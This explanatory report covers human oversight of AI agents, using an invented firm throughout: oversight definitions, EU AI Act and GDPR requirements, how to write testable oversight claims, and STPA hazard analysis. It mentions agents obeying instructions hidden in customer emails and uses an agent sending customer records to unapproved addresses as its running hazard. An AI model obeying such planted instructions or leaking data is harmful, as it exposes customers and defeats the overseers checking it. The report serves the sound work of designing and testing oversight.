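# Human oversight of AI systems: how design choices weaken it and how to verify that it works

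## What human oversight is, and when it exists only on paper

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and step in when its behaviour threatens to cause harm. Examples include a radiologist correcting an error in a computer-written report and a bank clerk reversing a payment that fraud software let through. An overseer is anyone who has this duty, whether they review single outputs, respond to alerts or audit the records afterwards. Several laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight for high-risk uses.

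The idea of human oversight predates current AI. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied automated machinery, observed that once a machine takes over the operating, a person's job becomes planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong and learning from the result. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply his scheme to AI in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They note that monitoring is the hardest of these jobs to keep doing well, because attention drifts and odd events start to look familiar.

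Monitoring has become even harder with recent AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as code, files and websites. Many agents produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that comes before an action or an answer. An overseer can read it, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that it may not reflect what drove the action. Developers also fit agents with guardrails, which are technical measures such as refusals, filters and permission limits that prevent harmful behaviour. Human oversight is meant to deal with the harm that guardrails miss.

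The running example is an invented firm whose AI agents have access to customer records. The agents handle 100,000 work sessions a day, answering customers and changing their accounts. The firm tells its clients that a human oversees the agents. What would have to be true for that statement to mean anything?

### A working definition

The most useful recent definition of human oversight comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The group judges effectiveness by whether harm becomes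 less likely and less severe.

Oversight has to be deliberate, so a lucky discovery doesn't count. If an accountant at the invented firm happens to notice a strange export of records, that isn't oversight, because nobody had given her the job, the training or the authority for it. Monitoring requires that the right information reach the overseer, and that she notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some workable action has to exist at that moment.

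Gaube and colleagues then divide oversight into at least three layers, which they illustrate from radiology:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects the AI-written report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight looks across many cases. A system designer might watch for drift, a change in the model's accuracy over time, and eventually retrain the model.
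- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order retraining.

The group describes compliance oversight, too, as real-time monitoring, though its own example sounds much slower. At the invented firm, a real-time overseer could stop one agent from sending out one customer's file. Someone in the systemic layer would have to notice that such transfers had tripled since the last model update, and a compliance officer would have to ask whether the firm's contracts permit them.

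The layers are roles, so one person can fill several, and a radiologist who keeps seeing the same mistake can report it to the developers. But when the group applied its framework to a hiring system, it found a risk that sharing the work between two formally appointed overseers would leave neither taking responsibility.

### Oversight and control

Some writers would call much of this control rather than oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control as operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as a programmed limit, a sandbox that isolates the system, or a shutdown procedure. Oversight either happens afterwards, through review and repair, or belongs to governance, where managers and regulators set policy and incentives. The paper uses "supervision" to cover both control and oversight.

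Oversight and control are not always easy to separate. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person monitors the system in real time and triggers a control when needed. Their example is an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe the same inspector, doing the same work, as someone who oversees the line from outside and rejects faulty products, or as part of a larger system that controls its own output. They leave the choice to management, provided the firm states how its method is meant to work.

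From here on, "human oversight" has the Dagstuhl group's wider sense, which covers both real-time intervention and later review. An overseer at the invented firm may well do both in a morning, so using two names for her job would be confusing. "Control" keeps the narrower meaning of a measure that acts before or during operation. The distinction still matters because, as Manheim and Homewood point out, oversight that is supposed to prevent harm needs a control to act through. For example, an alert can't prevent harm if the person who receives it has no way to stop the agent.

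### Approving, watching and auditing

A firm can place its overseers at different points. They can approve each action before it happens, an arrangement usually called "human in the loop". They can watch with the power to interrupt, like a driving instructor with her own brake pedal, which is usually called "human on the loop". Or they can audit afterwards. In the study behind *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, tutors read the logs of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers.

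According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), human approval of every decision is the strongest form of oversight but also the slowest, and reviewers start to rubber-stamp decisions as the volume grows. Watching the system keeps it fast, but the people watching become less vigilant over time. Reviewing aggregate performance works for large volumes but finds harm to individuals late.

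*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* summarises a taxonomy by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, who go further and argue that approval is not in itself oversight. If a process needs someone's approval to produce any output, they argue, that person is part of the process, whereas an overseer stands outside it and can correct it. That seems too strict for the shop manager, who may read each refund request carefully and reject the bad ones. But however oversight is defined, they are right on the practical point that she isn't overseeing anything if she signs every request as a matter of routine.

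Agents make all of these arrangements harder to maintain. Baum, Kiener and colleagues imagine a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she gains little over writing them herself. If she looks only at weekly patterns, she will miss a single message that gives away a colleague's unpublished results. The invented firm has the same problem on a larger scale. Reading each session for one minute would take about 1,667 hours a day, or some 208 people working eight-hour shifts, and a single session may contain many separate actions.

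Baum and colleagues propose doing part of the work before the agent starts. The responsible person sets rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, she inspects the logs and revises the rules. They present this as an addition to live intervention, since the stopping conditions determine when a human steps in. If an agent asks only after an irreversible step, the person has been notified but exercises no control, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

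### Four conditions, and a reviewer who fails one

An overseer's position does not show whether she can do the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the aim of reducing risk and derives four conditions that a person would need to meet to achieve it.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. She has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button is broken or her workplace ignores her objections by default. *Epistemic access* means that she knows enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. *Self-control* means that she can decide on a course of action and follow it through. She can lose this ability if she is exhausted or if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Fitting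 intentions* means that she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. A recruiter who must fill posts with the candidates who seem strongest and also guard against unfair selection may find that these duties conflict.

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. The account treats each condition as a matter of degree, and overseeing a factory robot demands something different from overseeing an admissions tool, so "effective" means effective enough for the setting. The account does not specify how much is enough.

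A reviewer at the invented firm oversees an agent that tries to send a file to an outside address. Her screen shows the words "file transfer requested", an approve button and an override button. The transfer goes ahead after ten seconds unless she objects. The override works, and she is awake, free to press it and concerned for the customers. She therefore has causal power, self-control and fitting intentions, provided ten seconds is enough time to reach the button. But she lacks epistemic access. She cannot see that the file holds 4,000 customer records or that the address belongs to nobody the firm deals with, and she could hardly check either fact in ten seconds.

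She could override everything, but that would stop every legitimate transfer along with the harmful one, and the firm would soon remove her ability to override. She could also guess which transfer to stop. Neither is what the firm's clients have in mind when they hear that a human oversees the agents, yet an inspector who asked only whether an override function exists would mark the requirement as met.

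*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops explored interface design and did not measure how many errors people caught, so they illustrate the time pressure but not its effect on accuracy. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a far more serious case, citing 2024 reports by Human Rights Watch and by Abraham on AI-assisted military targeting. According to those reports, officers approved the system's outputs in as little as 20 seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, and neither examined nor understood how the system had classified its targets.

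Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so a reviewer without the relevant knowledge is not responsible for the transfer she let through. A firm that records her name beside the approval can blame her, but the record protects nobody. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control, because the person is given responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. Overseers may sense this themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than participants who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

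### Meaningful human control

A related idea, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control over the use of force before anyone had precisely defined the term. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of it. The paper argues that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may only push a button by reflex when a light comes on. It then sets two necessary conditions, which apply to the whole system of people and machines.

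The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behavior would change if those reasons or facts were different. The paper's example of a tracking failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. An agent at the invented firm would fail in the same way if it withheld files marked "confidential" but released equally private files that nobody had marked.

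The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody satisfies the condition, even though everyone may be acting in good faith.

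Neither condition requires a human decision at the moment of action. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee good conduct either, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy them. The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues are more practical for judging a particular overseer, because an assessor can go through them at the overseer's desk. Tracing adds the question of whether anybody further up the chain understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, which the assessor cannot settle there.

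### Assumed and assured oversight

Human oversight is *assumed* when the only evidence for it is that a person has a formal role, such as a job title, an approve button or a line in a policy. We can call it *assured* if there is evidence that the person makes harm rarer or milder than it would otherwise be.

The presence of a human is poor evidence that oversight works. Ben Green's study of oversight policies, cited in *Humanwashing* (2026), found that talk of humans in loops can seem to satisfy legal and philosophical principles without empirical evidence that anything improves. The wider research is more mixed. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators caught the errors of automated systems, and to others in which people accepted wrong outputs or overrode correct ones. A firm therefore can't rely on the literature to show that its own oversight works or that it fails. According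 to Manheim and Homewood, whoever develops or deploys the system must name the risk, explain how the oversight deals with it and show why that is sufficient.

The records that firms already keep may not show much about whether oversight works. Suppose the invented firm's log shows that overseers approved 998 of 1,000 requests. The agents may be very reliable, or the overseers may be approving requests without checking them. Suppose also that five of the requests were harmful. The two refusals might have stopped two of those five, or they might have stopped none and needlessly delayed two customers. The approval rate is 99.8% in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to find out which requests were harmful and whether the overseers refused them.

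What counts as a changed outcome also depends on what the oversight is meant to achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals: taking over when the system fails, detecting and correcting its errors, and, most demanding, having human and machine together perform better than either alone. A firm that needs only the first should have evidence of successful takeovers, not just a survey showing that its overseers are satisfied.

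Such evidence holds only for the conditions under which it was gathered. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take the wheel when the sensors fail in rain. If a family starts using the car to send its children to school alone, the oversight is gone, even if every test of the original arrangement was sound.

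## What the law asks for, and how to turn it into a testable claim

The most detailed legal description of human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some of these are stand-alone systems for purposes such as recruitment, education, border control and access to essential services. Others are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops such a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the company that uses it.

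The invented firm's agents may well fall outside the high-risk category, since answering customers and changing their accounts are not in themselves on the list, although deciding who gets credit is. But the firm has told its clients that a human oversees the agents, and Article 14 is a reasonable first guess at what a client would take that to mean.

### Five abilities

Article 14 mainly binds the provider. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Article lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

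Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. At the invented firm, an overseer would have to know that an agent may obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a customer's email. The firm could teach her this in a training course, but the Article does not specify how to check whether she would then recognise a session in which this happened.

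They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. This is a weak requirement, because a person can know about the bias and still have it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. A provider could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with an on-screen warning, but such a warning may well not have prevented the radiologists' errors.

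Next, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available. Such tools can lead to worse decisions. The EDPS also cites a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described on paper. Their choices were significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

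The remaining two abilities concern action. An overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar means that brings it to a halt in a safe state. At the invented firm, she could override an agent by refusing one transfer, and reverse a mistaken change of address by restoring the old one, but she cannot reverse the sending of a file to a stranger. Halting may not be safe either, since an agent stopped halfway through moving a customer's data between two accounts may leave both of them wrong. The Article sets no time limit for any of these actions, although whether a stop button is useful often depends on the time available.

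The list in Article 14 covers much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access, and it touches on self-control. It leaves out fitting intentions, which mattered in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. According to the EDPS, employees were formally responsible for validating the notices and could in theory override them, but internal targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. If a system gave people in that position all five abilities on the list, the notices would still go out.

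Article 14 therefore requires the provider to make effective oversight possible, but does not directly require proof that it happens. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they have set in advance, and the tests must ensure compliance with the group of requirements that includes Article 14. A demanding regulator could use this to ask for test results on oversight. But no provision specifies what share of harmful outputs a person must catch, so the provider would largely choose its own pass mark.

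### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has one stricter rule, for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database). The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who simply follows the first catches no further errors. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Both will confirm only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if the second follows the first. In practice the figure will usually lie somewhere in between, because two people looking at the same blurred picture tend to be wrong about the same faces.

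The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These areas include many of the uses in which someone could lose their liberty because of a false match.

### What the deployer must do

The provider's design is of little use without suitable people, who are the deployer's responsibility. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system in line with its instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

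This duty concerns the overseer's qualifications and authority, so a deployer could show that she holds a certificate and has the right to halt the system without showing that she has ever caught a problem. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, reports that some teams just point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. The logs are more promising, since an assessor could compare what the system did with how the overseer responded. But Article 26 only requires deployers to keep the logs and does not require anyone to make that comparison.

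Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from that August. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the sectoral laws in its Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers the whole block of rules containing both Articles.

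The Omnibus also softened the duty on providers and deployers to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now need only take measures to support the development of that literacy. Deployers of high-risk systems must still assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence", according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended Act.

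### The missing standard

The postponement was partly due to late technical standards. Standards turn the general wording of a law into specific requirements. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard can get a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard on human oversight, among other subjects.

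That standard exists only as a draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. The wording may still change, and nobody can yet rely on the draft for a presumption of conformity.

The draft's structure is still encouraging. DIN's published contents list has separate clauses on reaction time, overload, cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, testing for automation bias, and keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent of one another. If the final standard requires providers to test for automation bias, rather than only mention it, it will add something Article 14 lacks. However, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British entry for the same draft, describes it as mainly for organisations that place AI systems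 on the market or put them into service. It may be less useful to a deployer that buys a well-designed system and then gives its reviewers 15 seconds per case. International guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, is also being developed. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists the draft as open for comment until February 2026.

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions but does not describe good oversight. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention,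 express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a company can't avoid it just by having a clerk sign each decision. Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, fabricated human involvement doesn't count, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 dealt with a subtler version of the same problem. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank that received the score refused to lend to her. She asked the agency for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held instead that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it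 in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

So the Court looked at what happened to applicants after the score arrived, not only at who formally made the final decision. This means a reviewer's record of decisions may be legally relevant. If a bank's reviewers accept practically every score, their presence may not take the decision outside Article 22. But the Court didn't say how much reliance on the score is too much.

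The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act allows solely automated decisions in more cases than before, but people affected by significant ones can still make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

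Both laws require more than nominal human involvement. The GDPR and its UK counterpart make companies responsible for demonstrating compliance, so a company that relies on human involvement should have evidence that the person influences decisions. That evidence doesn't show that she improves them. A loan officer who overturns a third of the system's recommendations on a whim influences the bank's decisions but may be making them worse. Neither rule covers every harm. Both concern decisions about individuals, so they might cover an agent closing a customer's account at the invented firm, but a leak of customer records falls under separate data security duties. The Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

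The EDPS paper sets a higher standard than any of these laws, but it has no legal force and does not claim to interpret the law. It calls oversight "meaningful" if active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. It recommends regular external audits of how far overseers depend on the system. It mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing domestic violence risk, which found that police officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the deployer should presume that the decisions are automated. It also sees an urgent need for standard measures of how well overseers perform, which do not yet exist.

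### Green's argument against requiring oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on government and technology, thinks that laws of this kind can do positive harm. His 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 policies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many policies allow governments to use algorithms in important decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
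2. That condition protects the public only if people can judge the algorithm's advice and correct it when it is wrong.
3. The evidence indicates that people cannot reliably do this. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and bring in biases of their own, and explanations of the algorithm do not solve the problem.
4. Such policies therefore fail to provide the protection they promise.
5. They nevertheless make flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because officials can say that a person has the final word. They also let agencies and vendors pass the blame for failures to front-line staff.
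6. So a requirement of human oversight can leave the public worse off, by making it easier to adopt systems that should have been repaired or rejected.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The two medical experiments above support it, and so does a study by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS summarises. In field experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some participants received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The problem may also get worse as systems improve. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out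 that people come to trust accurate systems, and that those who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails.

The fifth premise is partly a claim about institutions, so experiments on individuals cannot establish it. Some real examples fit it, such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. The EDPS says that its providers had relied on doctors to catch the errors, although many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. It warns that relying on people as the last safeguard risks legitimising defective systems. But it's hard to know how often an agency would have dropped a bad system if it could not have pointed to a human overseer.

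Those who believe oversight can work answer that the third premise is too general. People fail at oversight under particular conditions, many of which an organisation can change. It can train overseers on examples of the system's failures, which research cited by the EDPS found to reduce automation bias. It can also have them record their own judgment before they see the system's output, give them more time, and protect them from punishment when they override it. Johann Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be biased or mistaken. Under his six principles, as the EDPS summarises them, organisations would justify their use of the system in detailed reports, rotate supervisors, involve several people in decisions, limit each body's mandate, answer to the courts, and be transparent, which includes publishing the results of tests of their oversight.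 Laux says this would not guarantee risk-free systems.

This reply seems right but incomplete, given how mixed the research is. If legislators require oversight everywhere, some organisations will provide it without changing any of those conditions.

Whether or not the matter is settled, Green would move the burden of proof to the institution, in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for a decision would first have to justify that use and give empirical evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Someone optimistic about oversight can accept the first stage, because good oversight should pass it.

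The remedy would require agencies to renew their evidence as conditions change, and small agencies may struggle to produce any. The second stage also suits governments better than companies. Nobody votes on the invented firm's agents, so its clients or an independent assessor would have to do the reviewing, and audit laws and voluntary accords differ in how far they provide for that. But the first stage applies fairly easily to a private firm. If the firm says that a human oversees its agents, it should have to show that this oversight makes a difference, which requires a statement precise enough to test.

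### Writing an oversight claim

An oversight claim is a testable statement of which harm people are to prevent, who is to prevent it, how reliably and by when. It also needs operating conditions, because reviewers who cope on a quiet Tuesday may not cope at three in the morning during a surge. For the invented firm, the parts might be:

- Harm: an agent sends customer records to an outside address that the firm has not approved.
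- Overseer: the reviewers on shift, who have trained on the agents' known failures and may halt any session without asking a manager.
- Required reliability: they stop at least 95% of the sessions that begin such a transfer.
- Deadline: before any of the records leave the firm's network.
- Operating conditions: up to 100,000 sessions a day, at any hour, with the present model, tools, guardrails and staffing.

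The testable claim is that the reviewers on shift stop at least 95% of sessions that begin sending customer records to an unapproved outside address, before the records leave, at any hour and at volumes of up to 100,000 sessions a day.

Some terms in that sentence need defining before anyone runs a test. "Begin" could mean when the agent opens the file or when it requests the transfer, and the choice affects how long the reviewers have. The firm might choose the request, since agents routinely open customer files for legitimate reasons. The 95% must also refer to all sessions in which an agent begins a harmful transfer, including those nobody looked at. If the firm's monitoring misses half of these sessions, the reviewers cannot meet the target even if they make no mistakes on the rest.

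The firm also has to decide how to count the transfers that its guardrails block. Suppose a filter automatically blocks 90 out of 100 harmful transfers and the reviewers stop five of the remaining ten. Together they keep the records inside the firm in 95 cases, but the reviewers catch only half of what reaches them. The firm may reasonably report the combined figure, which its clients may care about most, but presenting it as the work of human overseers would be misleading. The claim above is about the reviewers, so the firm should count only the transfers that the filter lets through.

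The claim also needs a limit on false alarms, because a reviewer who halted every outgoing file would meet the 95% target but make the agents useless. The limit could be that reviewers interrupt no more than 0.1% of harmless sessions, which would allow about 100 needless interruptions a day at the invented firm.

Suppose an assessor stages 100 harmful transfers under the stated conditions, without warning the reviewers, and they stop 80. If the true rate were 95%, she would expect about five to get through, and 20 is far too many to be bad luck. The claim has failed, so the firm has to improve its oversight or promise less. The same test could not refute the claim that "a human is in the loop", which would be true whether the reviewers stopped 95 of the transfers or none. The assessor could refute that claim only by finding that no reviewer was there.

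A precise claim can still set too low a target. Suppose that ten sessions a day begin a harmful transfer that the filter doesn't block. If 95% of these are stopped, one still gets through every two days on average, or about 180 a year. At 4,000 records per file, the firm would lose more than 700,000 records a year while meeting its target. Its clients may well find that unacceptable and ask for 99.9%, or for a guardrail that keeps such files from leaving at all. Somebody at the firm has to justify the choice of 95%, and to do so again whenever the model, the workload or the number of reviewers changes.

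## Finding the design decisions that weaken oversight

If the invented firm's reviewers stop only 80 of 100 staged transfers, the firm knows its oversight falls short, but not why. The reviewers may be careless, or the cause may be a decision somebody in another department made months ago, such as sending alerts in batches to save computing costs. Safety engineers have methods for finding such decisions on paper, before a test or an accident exposes them.

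### Mapping who controls what

These methods often start from a map that engineers call a control structure. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes it as a set of loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, team or program) sends commands to whatever it controls and receives information back. The controller also has an internal model of the state of what it controls, and if this model is wrong, its commands may do harm even though no part is broken.

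The handbook gives an example from a flight simulator at the University of Graz, where the brake pedals kept breaking although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software left out this movement, so the pilots pressed harder and longer than necessary. The fault was the missing information, and stronger pedals or better-trained pilots might have helped only a little.

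A simple map of the invented firm's oversight might look like this:

| Who | Command | What comes back | Delay | If the command fails | If the information fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer on shift | Halt a session or refuse a transfer | An alert about the transfer | 8 seconds | The file leaves despite her objection | She doesn't know there is anything to stop |
| Security lead | Change what agents may open and where they may send files | A list of current permissions | Up to a month | Agents keep access they should have lost | Old exceptions pile up |
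| Monitoring engineer | Change the alert rules | The number of alerts and false alarms | A week | The old rules keep running | He deletes a rule that still matters |
| Operations manager | Set shifts and targets | Queue length and time per case | A day | Nobody covers the night shift | Rushed reviews look like efficiency |
| Nobody named | Suspend all the agents | Nothing specified | Unknown | The agents keep running | Nobody learns that they should suspend them |

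Delays are easy to leave off such a map, but they matter. The reviewer has ten seconds to object to a transfer, so if the alert takes eight seconds to reach her, she has two left to decide. Probably nobody chose to give her two seconds, since one team set the ten-second limit and another bought the alert software.

Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the map can by itself make some flaws obvious. A controller may lack the information needed to choose a safe command, or information may go to people who can't act on it. The monitoring engineer above has the first problem because he sees how many alerts were false, but not how many harmful sessions raised no alert. As a result, every rule he deletes looks like an improvement.

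The map also shows how the firm has divided responsibility. If several reviewers can each halt an agent directly, they can act quickly, but each may assume that another will do it. A chain of command makes it clearer who is responsible but takes longer. A line on the map shows only that a channel exists, not whether the agent stops when told to or whether the alert is accurate.

### Working through one command

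System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a systematic way to search such a map for problems. It grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that accidents in complex systems often come from unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. The handbook cites the Mars Polar Lander, whose sensors produced a false signal when its legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensor noise was expected, but the software requirements didn't cover it.

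*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. Here is how they might apply to the reviewer's power to halt a session.

**Step 1.** The firm names the loss it wants to avoid: customers' private data reaching strangers. It then names the hazard, a system state that could lead to that loss in bad enough circumstances. Here, that state is an agent sending customer records to an unapproved outside address. Finally, the firm restates the hazard as a constraint: agents must not send records to such addresses, and if one starts to, someone or something must stop it before the records leave.

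**Step 2.** The firm draws the map.

**Step 3.** For each command, the analyst asks in what circumstances it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

- *The command is missing.* The reviewer doesn't halt the session when an agent asks to send customer records to an unapproved address.
- *The command itself does harm.* She halts a session while the agent is moving a customer's data between two accounts, and both end up wrong.
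- *The timing is wrong.* She halts the session after the first records have left.
- *The command ends too soon or lasts too long.* She suspends the session, but the suspension expires before she has checked the file, and the agent carries on.

The last possibility only arises for commands that have a duration, such as a suspension. The harmful halt doesn't fit the hazard from step 1, since no data reach a stranger. In such cases, the handbook advises checking whether the list of hazards is incomplete. Here the list is incomplete, and the firm should add the hazard that customer accounts may contain wrong data.

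The handbook also recommends a fixed format for each entry, which states the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. An entry might read, "The reviewer gives the halt command too late when an agent has begun sending customer records to an unapproved address (hazard 1)." The context has to describe the real situation, not what the reviewer believes, because her mistaken beliefs belong with the possible causes, which are listed in the next step.

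**Step 4.** The analyst works round the loop and asks how the error could come about. A late halt has at least four explanations:

1. The alert is accurate and arrives promptly, but the reviewer waits for her manager's permission.
2. The alert reaches her late.
3. She presses the button in time, but the command waits in a queue behind other commands.
4. The command reaches the agent, but the agent has already passed the file to a mail server, which sends it anyway.

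More training for the reviewer would fix none of these. It might be better to make the mail server hold every outgoing file until a reviewer releases it, rather than send it after ten seconds. A late review would then make the customer wait instead of exposing the records. But the new "release" command needs the same analysis, because a reviewer with a long queue may release files without looking at them.

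Leveson and Thomas advise listing unsafe commands even when a safeguard already exists, because STPA covers the worst case, in which the safeguard may fail too. The late halt therefore belongs on the firm's list, even though a filter already blocks most bad transfers.

The handbook reports that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at a much lower cost. This is a strong claim, and it comes from the people who developed and teach the method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have allowed Google to prevent at least four major incidents. That result is encouraging, but the judgment was made in hindsight, and the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's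 services rather than the oversight of AI.

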